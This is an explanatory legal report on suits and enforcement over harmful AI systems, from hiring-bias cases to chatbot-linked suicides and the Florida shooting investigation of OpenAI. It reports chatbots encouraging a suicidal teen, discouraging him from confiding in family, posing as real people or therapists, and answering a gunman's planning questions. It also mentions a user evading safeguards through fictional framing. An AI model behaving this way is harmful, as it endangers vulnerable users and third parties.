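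The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it, and offered no opinion on causation. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested using graduation year as a substitute for age. If the applicants cannot build an age comparison, suing the developer will have given them a single defendant able to pay damages, but not the proof they need.

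Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and few would have enough back pay at stake to interest a lawyer.

### The EEOC before and after April 2025

The EEOC cannot fine a private employer. If it finds discrimination and cannot negotiate a settlement, it has to sue. In May 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified people in all. One applicant had exposed the rule in March 2020, when she reapplied with a later date of birth and an otherwise identical application and the company offered her an interview.

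iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, less than $1,825 each on average, and a consent decree followed in September 2023. News reports often called this the first settlement over AI hiring bias. But Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that even before 2025 the agency had never sued over an employer's use of AI. The two descriptions differ because the software applied fixed age limits, which somebody had to write down. The EEOC could therefore allege intentional discrimination without any statistics.

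On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. In September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its offices to close complaints based solely on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, moved to drop disparate impact from its credit rules.

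An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so courts must still hear these cases. When the EEOC closes a complaint, it notifies the worker, who then has 90 days to sue. Judge Lin certified the age collective 23 days after the order. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, has since filed arguments supporting the disparate-impact theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The withdrawal still deprives workers of a free investigator with the power to demand an employer's records before any lawsuit, and those with modest claims and no lawyer lose the most.

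Another suit, in California, accuses Eightfold AI of secretly compiling reports that ranked applicants by their "likelihood of success". Its main claims rest on consumer reporting laws, which concern notice and consent, so the plaintiffs do not need statistics showing that any group did worse.

### Massachusetts and the lender

State attorneys general can also continue enforcement without the federal government. On 10 July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that had used AI models to decide who could borrow and at what price. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model took account of the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised even creditworthy Black and Hispanic applicants because they were more likely to have attended colleges with high rates. The office also objected to a "knockout rule" that automatically refused applicants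 without at least a green card, and alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal results.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, reduce the risk of unfair lending and report regularly on its compliance, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The money goes to the state, and borrowers elsewhere have to rely on their own attorneys general. Earnest signed an assurance of discontinuance in place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Breaking it would count as initial evidence of a new violation.

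Unlike the Workday plaintiffs, the state could demand the lender's records and question its staff before bringing a case. It relied on a broad consumer-protection law as well as fair-lending rules. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the settlement as an example of states acting while federal agencies scale back, though the gap would remain in states whose attorneys general are less willing to act.

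### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case as part of a wider federal effort against state AI laws. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*.

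Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May, 13 days after lawmakers introduced it. The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that companies must still keep records and tell people about AI used in important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The court's order, which also covers replacement legislation, bars enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

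Only the state attorney general may enforce the new law, so an applicant cannot sue for a missing notice. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Developers and deployers can still face civil claims for unlawful discrimination, but the applicant must prove the discrimination, and without the old duty of care there will be fewer company assessments to use as evidence.

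### No crime to prosecute

Congress set no criminal penalty for discriminatory hiring. The only crime in the age-discrimination statute is obstructing the agency's staff, and a separate federal law punishes the use of force or threats to stop someone from applying for a job because of their race. A company that lied to investigators could face a charge for the lie itself, like the one Cruise admitted.

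Discriminatory hiring is a crime in France, punishable by up to three years in prison. But prosecutors must prove intent, so a case like Mobley's, which rests on results alone, would fail there.

### Days from rejection to outcome

The Workday count starts on 24 September 2020, the first day the age-discrimination collective action covers. The iTutorGroup count starts in late March 2020, when the applicant exposed the rule.

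| Route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory civil suit by the EEOC, iTutorGroup | Consent decree, about day 1,250 | The same decree |
| Attorney general's settlement, Earnest | Assurance signed up to 11 years after the AI models came into use | The same settlement |
| Statutory civil suit by applicants, Workday | Order to help notify applicants, day 1,695 | Open; hearing due on day 2,357 |
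| Attorney general's enforcement, Colorado | None | None |
| Criminal prosecution | Not available | Not available |

Workday's only binding obligations so far are procedural, such as identifying the customers that used its AI features. No court has ordered it to change the software, which employers have used throughout the case.

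## Suicides linked to chatbots: families' suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Parents who sue a chatbot company over a child's suicide usually have the conversation itself, saved on the child's phone or account, whereas the job applicants suing Workday have to infer what its software did from patterns in thousands of rejections. The parents still have to prove that the conversation caused the death and that the company is legally responsible for text its software generated. No jury has decided either question. Character.AI, the first chatbot company to face such a suit, settled in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still contesting the suits against it.

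### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them written by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in November 2021 after leaving Google. Google rehired both men in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

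Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, Legal Newsline reported. He grew attached to a chatbot based on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen, and their conversations became romantic and sexual. On 28 February 2024 he asked the chatbot what would happen if he came home to her right away. Its reply urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

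The exchange is strong but ambiguous evidence. Character.AI could have argued that the software was only continuing a love story, since the reply did not mention death. But Sewell had earlier promised the chatbot that he would "keep living" and try to get back to her, which suggests that coming home meant something else to him.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024, 237 days after his death. It was the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. Most of her claims were in tort, such as negligence and defective design, but one was under Florida's statute on deceptive trade practices.

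### What the judge decided

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025, day 448. Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) goes through the ruling claim by claim.

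The most important part of the ruling concerned product liability. American law holds the maker of a defective product strictly liable, so an injured person need not prove carelessness. Courts have generally refused to extend this rule to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide, brought by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. Judge Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's claims, treating Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app but not for those arising from "ideas or expressions within the app".

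Some complaints fall clearly on one side of this line. An app that never checks its users' ages has the same flaw whatever its characters talk about. The reply about coming home is harder to place. Garcia could blame it on a design that kept a child in a romance and failed to react to signs of danger, while Character.AI could call it a line of dialogue. The EU's new product liability law will raise a similar problem because it excludes information.

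On negligence, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care if, as Garcia alleged, they knew the risks when they released the app. She let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component, helped integrate it into the product, and knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. The deception claim survived because some characters allegedly insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Therapist". She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother.

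No court ever decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or what Google had actually known.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts have repeatedly thrown out suits that blamed a song, film or game for a death. In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Judge Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output of a large language model, the AI system behind a chatbot, is speech.

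*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because people use chatbots to get ideas and information, and a government free to ban chatbot answers on a political subject could restrict what they read. But a songwriter chooses words to convey something, whereas nobody at Character.AI chose or even saw the reply that Sewell received.

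Whether chatbot output counts as speech may also matter less than both sides assumed. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and telephone to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence even though her messages were speech. If a court held that chatbot output is speech too, families could still argue that the law may punish this kind of speech, and claims about missing age checks would hardly be affected.

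Character.AI asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. The digital-rights groups CDT and EFF supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but the judge refused it in July 2025. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her earlier ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". Social media companies have relied on this rule for decades. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to it, because its own software generates the replies.

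Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* does not support a claim that broad, because the defendants did not raise the defence in their motion to dismiss and Judge Conway did not rule on it. Older cases are a better guide. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website lost Section 230 protection for content it had helped to create. In 2021 the same court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed the user's speed, because their claim concerned the app's design, not a message someone had posted.

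Character.AI would have had a somewhat better argument than OpenAI, because its users write the characters' descriptions. A user may have decided that Daenerys should be romantic and possessive, but did not write the sentences the chatbot sent to Sewell.

### The settlement

On 7 January 2026, day 679, Judge Conway gave the parties 90 days to complete a settlement. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle several suits over injuries to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers. In April, the parties in a Colorado case were still working on the final terms. The Garcia case was dismissed on 15 October 2026, day 960, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

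The settlement sums are confidential, which helps the companies because the next family's lawyers have no figure to start from. Garcia agreed to settle 442 days after she sued, much sooner than the families in the Florida Tesla case got a result, but she gave up the chance of a public verdict.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August, 137 days after his death. They brought claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and a statutory claim for unfair business practices.

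According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened. In October 2025 the parents added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its rules before his death. They said earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, while later ones required it to stay in the conversation. If they can prove that managers knew this change was dangerous, they will have a basis for punitive damages.

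OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had not caused the death. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also blamed misuse, because its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Adam had got around some of those safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction.

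The misuse defence looks the weaker of the two. Under California law a manufacturer must allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. Repeated referrals to a helpline may also hurt the company's case, since they show that the software had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

Causation is the harder problem for the family. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, so someone else's carelessness is not its legal cause, with exceptions such as when a hospital has taken charge of a patient. In 1988 California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they were advising. OpenAI can argue that it owes ChatGPT's users no greater duty than a pastor owes the people he counsels. The parents' best reply is that they allege ChatGPT made Adam's condition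 worse, while the church was accused mainly of failing to get the young man proper treatment.

### The coordinated cases in California

Stan reported that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. California has grouped many of them in the San Francisco court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. One judge handles the disputes the cases share, such as which internal documents OpenAI must produce and whether ChatGPT is a product. Unlike the members of a class action, each family keeps its own claim and must prove its own causation. None of the cases had reached a verdict by early December 2026.

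On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expects to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT that, his family alleges, persuaded him that life was suffering. According to the family's lawyers, Mathias had no history of mental illness and police found no other cause for his death. If the evidence bears this out, OpenAI will not be able to use the answer it gave to the Raines. The plaintiffs in the other two suits survived what they describe as psychosis brought on by the chatbot.

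The new suits also accuse OpenAI of manslaughter and of deliberately encouraging suicide. Both are crimes in California, but the suits are civil, so the lower standard of proof applies. Proving deliberate encouragement would still require evidence of what somebody at OpenAI intended. No prosecutor is known to have charged a chatbot company over a suicide. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over several harms, including a university shooting.

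### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the form of American bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Lawsuits were only part of the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's report of the chief executive's court declaration, puts computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025. Monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, and by August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

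A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the company and the collection of earlier judgments. A family that wants compensation must file a claim with the bankruptcy court and wait with the other creditors. Criminal prosecutions are exempt, and government suits to enforce safety or consumer protection laws are largely exempt too. A state can still win an injunction or have a court set the amount of a penalty, but it has to collect the money alongside the other creditors.

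Two state actions could therefore continue. Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the Garcia settlement order. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board had brought an action over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that other states had also investigated the company and tried to agree terms with it before it filed for bankruptcy.

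The exemption is less useful if the company sells its business. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. After such a sale, Kentucky could win its case against a company that no longer runs a chatbot. The buyer would have to obey the law from then on, but an injunction against the old owner would not automatically bind the buyer.

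The states therefore tried to write safety conditions into the sale. They asked for age checks that do not rely on a birthdate the user types in, limits on open-ended chat for minors, and a chance for users to delete their data. The draft sale contract contained none of their nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Judge Brendan Shannon then indicated that he would overrule 40 states' objections to the bidding rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*).

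The states had more success on user data. The court ordered that an independent privacy expert review any sale of user information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge also made Character.AI reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the newly formed company that wanted to buy the app and its chat histories. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reported that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

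Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no accounts of under-18s would go to the buyer. The promise covers the 2.1 million American accounts whose users declared they were under 18, but not the accounts of children who gave a false age, of whom the states believe there were many. The judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

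### What is left for the families and the states

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the auction raised $24.7 million in cash. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI owns. The total of $44.7 million is less than Character.AI's debts, which Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts at more than $50 million.

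Much of that money will be spent before ordinary creditors receive anything. The costs of the bankruptcy, including the lawyers' fees, are paid first. If the company kept losing $8 million a month until the planned closing date of 31 December, it would lose about $21 million during the bankruptcy. A family with an unpaid claim would share what remained with the company's suppliers and other creditors, and would probably recover only a fraction of what it is owed. It is not public whether the families who settled in January had already been paid.

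Families have better prospects against the other defendants. The filing does not normally protect Google or the founders, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma opioid bankruptcy that a court cannot cancel victims' claims against such outsiders without the victims' consent. Garcia's decision to sue Google therefore looks wise. Her success against Google's motion to dismiss gives later families a model, though Google could still win on the facts. Any liability insurance Character.AI held may also pay.

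The states can expect to recover little money. If the case became a Chapter 7 liquidation, their penalties would rank behind ordinary debts. So far they have gained the privacy review and the exclusion of children's accounts from the sale, a protection the families' suits had not sought.

### Regulators in Washington and Rome

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested their products and limited harm to children. The FTC did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. The companies had to answer but did not have to change anything, and the FTC would need a separate case to punish them.

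Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a companion chatbot more than a year before Sewell Setzer died. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check.

On 30 March Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a similar order over ChatGPT, ten days after a software bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI cut off access in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training. Clearview had ignored the authority's orders, but OpenAI wanted Italian customers and complied within a month.

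The Garante's fines took much longer. It announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, almost 21 months after the block, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy for the period and challenged it in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, 798 days after the Replika order.

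### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline. On 29 October 2025, five months after Judge Conway's ruling and seven weeks after the FTC's orders, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. The states object that the ban depends on identifying minors correctly, does not cover a feature called Stories, and is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

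On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in late September 2025 and began using software to estimate users' ages in January 2026. The following month it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT. Since 7 May 2026 adults have been able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if its reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm.

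California has turned some of these measures into legal duties. Since 1 January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots there must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is larger. Parents elsewhere mostly depend on general tort law and on the measures companies choose to keep.

### Days from harm to outcome

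The count starts from the death in each of the two families' suits and from the data leak in the Italian case against OpenAI. The other actions have no single date of harm.

| Route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tort suit, Garcia | Settlement, by day 679 | Dismissal after settlement, day 960 |
| Tort suit, Raine | None | Open after more than 600 days |
| State suit, Kentucky | None known | Open; filed 8 January 2026 |
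| Regulator action, FTC | Orders to supply information, September 2025 | None announced |
| Regulator action, Italy, ChatGPT | Block, day 10 | Fine announced on day 641; a court later suspended it |
| Regulator action, Italy, Replika | Block, 2 February 2023 | Fine 798 days after the block |
| Criminal prosecution | None known | None |

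## The Florida State University shooting: can a chatbot's maker be an accomplice?

The families suing over suicides say that a chatbot harmed the person using it, whereas prosecutors in Florida are investigating whether OpenAI helped a ChatGPT user murder other people. If they charged and convicted the company as an accomplice, it would be legally guilty of the murders themselves.

### The gunman's own case

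On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire near the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee, killing Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, who both worked on the campus, and wounding five or six other people, depending on the account. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, with two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder. They intend to seek the death penalty, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026). Investigators say Ikner used the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy.

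Ikner's trial was due to start on 19 October 2026 but will now take place in June 2027, more than two years after the shooting (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). The court file already contains more than 200 AI messages, which can serve as evidence of what he was planning. They are much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because they don't show what anyone at the company knew. The state's two cases may also conflict, because if the attorney general maintains that ChatGPT shares the guilt, Ikner's lawyers can repeat that claim when they argue against a death sentence.

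### What the logs are said to show

Prosecutors who reviewed the logs say Ikner asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, when the campus was busiest, and how much attention shootings attract. He asked some of these questions minutes before the attack. The state alleges that ChatGPT answered them, and that Ikner had discussed Nazis and political violence in earlier conversations.

Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's civil case, gives two versions of one question from Ikner. In one paragraph, he asks how many people he would need to kill to become notorious. Two paragraphs later, the question is how many deaths a school shooting needs to get national attention. The difference matters a great deal, because the first version is close to a confession and the second is something a journalism student might ask.

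OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. She also said that OpenAI contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

### The criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a first inquiry on 9 April 2026, 357 days after the shooting (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Uthmeier, who was running for election that November, announced a criminal investigation by the state's Office of Statewide Prosecution on 21 April, 369 days after the shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier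 Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and its rules on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. They already had the conversations, and seem to have been looking for a person who had made a decision about them.

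Later in April Uthmeier widened the investigation to cover the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had also consulted ChatGPT. The investigation was still open on 8 September, and no charges against OpenAI or its employees have become public. Uthmeier said in April that he was unsure whether the company was criminally liable.

### Aid, knowledge and intent

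Florida's accomplice statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Principal in first degree*, covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime. The accomplice need not be at the scene and faces the same punishment as the person who carried out the crime. A Florida District Court of Appeal (2013) quoted the two-part test that judges give to juries. The defendant must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have done or said something that was intended to help or encourage the crime, and that did so.

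Actual help is the easiest part of the test for the state to prove. Somebody who tells a killer when a building will be full has helped him, even if the university's website gives the same information, so OpenAI's point about public sources doesn't settle this part. It is harder to identify something OpenAI itself did or said. Nobody at the company wrote ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court to treat them as the company's own words. They could rely instead on things that people at OpenAI did, such as releasing a model with weak safeguards, but those people did not know who Ikner was. Uthmeier also complains that OpenAI did not alert the police, but criminal law rarely treats silence as aid unless the silent person had a legal duty to speak.

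The jury test doesn't list knowledge separately, but nobody can intend to help with a crime they know nothing about. No public evidence shows that an OpenAI employee read Ikner's messages before the shooting. Uthmeier has suggested that it might be enough if people at OpenAI knew that "this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and put profit first. But that is awareness of a general risk, like a carmaker's knowledge that some of its customers will drive drunk, which doesn't make it an accomplice when one of them kills somebody. Adding together what several employees knew, as a federal court once allowed in the Bank of New England case, wouldn't help prosecutors either, because it wouldn't show that anyone wanted the crime to happen.

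Nothing now public supports the intent element of the accomplice theory. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone whose intent the law attributes to OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. The US Supreme Court has twice refused to extend aiding-and-abetting liability in this direction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) it rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State group's accounts. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) it rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. Both were civil cases under federal law, so they do not bind a Florida criminal court, but the intent requirement in Florida's test is at least as strict.

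Uthmeier also skips this step in his remark about a person behind the screen. A librarian who answered the same questions without guessing the reason would not be guilty of murder. The remark is persuasive because listeners imagine a friend who received the questions one after another, minutes before the attack. That friend might have guessed the reason, and a jury could have inferred the rest.

### A lesser charge and a new law

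Manslaughter would fit the accusation better. In Florida it includes killing someone through culpable negligence, roughly a reckless disregard for human life, so prosecutors wouldn't need to prove anyone wanted the deaths. They would still have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused deaths that Ikner allegedly chose to inflict.

Florida has tried to convict a company of homicide before. In 1999, Miami prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, with murder and manslaughter over the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people. The firm had sent oxygen generators to the plane without safety caps. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2001, when SabreTech pleaded no contest to a hazardous-materials offence and agreed to donate $500,000. The evidence against SabreTech was stronger than anything now public about OpenAI, because SabreTech's own staff had handled the generators.

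On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors charge any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that contributes to a crime. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state (CBS News, *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*). Uthmeier also said his office was examining how much executives knew and how closely they were involved (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

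The proposal's most important detail is what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, which Uthmeier's office did not specify, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Convictions would be much easier if the law had no such requirement, like the British workplace-safety offences that need no guilty mind, but little would change if it kept the present one. Either way, the law could not apply to the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The legislature will not consider it before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session.

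### The widow's suit

The widow of one of the two men killed sued OpenAI in federal court in northern Florida on 10 May 2026, 388 days after the shooting. Her case, *Joshi v. OpenAI*, does not depend on the attorney general's decisions, and as a civil plaintiff she has to prove her claims only on the balance of probabilities.

The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her most useful precedent may be a 1997 federal appeals ruling about *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The court let the victims' relatives sue the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI will not make a similar concession, so she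 would do better with a claim that requires proof only of carelessness or a defective design.

If she wins, Florida's rules on dividing blame could help her. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to a careless driver. But in 1997, after a gunman shot a customer in a poorly guarded car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let Wal-Mart and its landlord reduce their share this way because the gunman had acted intentionally. If a court applied that rule here, OpenAI could owe the whole loss. That would matter a lot to the family, since Ikner almost certainly couldn't pay his share.

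### Florida's consumer case

The state filed its civil suit on 1 June 2026, 410 days after the shooting, in Highlands County, a rural part of central Florida. The defendants are five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, and the attorney general called the case the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI. About half a dozen of the complaint's 309 paragraphs concern the FSU shooting. The others cover suicides, children's data, bad tax advice and Altman's career.

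Four of the ten counts rest on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A practice is deceptive under the Act if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The state can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Carelessness can therefore be enough, whereas an accomplice to murder must want the murder to happen.

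This difference changes what the state needs to prove with the shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To win on that claim, the state must show that ChatGPT wasn't safe for teenagers and that a reasonable parent could have believed it was. It needn't show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Ikner was an adult, so his case has little bearing on the claim. It is more relevant to the accusation that OpenAI hid the risk of ChatGPT helping violent people.

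The penalties could still be large. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. OpenAI can reply that phrases such as "core to our mission" are too vague to mislead anyone, and that much of the advertising Florida complains about shows people running farms or selling tamales and makes no promise about safety.

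The remaining six counts are harder for the state. The negligence and defective-product claims require proof that ChatGPT caused harm. The last count accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and courts have been reluctant to extend public nuisance law to lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court declined to do so when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

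Florida wants damages, honest warnings and an order against collecting young children's data without verified parental consent. It has since also asked for a temporary halt to OpenAI's development of new models (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

OpenAI has been fighting to keep the case away from a state jury, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported. The state anticipated this and expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint. A company sued by a state government also can't move the case to federal court merely because the company is from another state. OpenAI's best chance of getting into federal court is probably the fourth count, which draws on the federal rules on children's privacy.

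### Eight more states

In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states use the same outside lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages.

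The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and they cite violence as one example. They also say it took children's data without proper consent. None of the main accusations requires proof that OpenAI wanted anyone hurt. Montana adds a claim under state privacy law, and Iowa adds a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix compare the suits to those against Meta, which settled with states in August.

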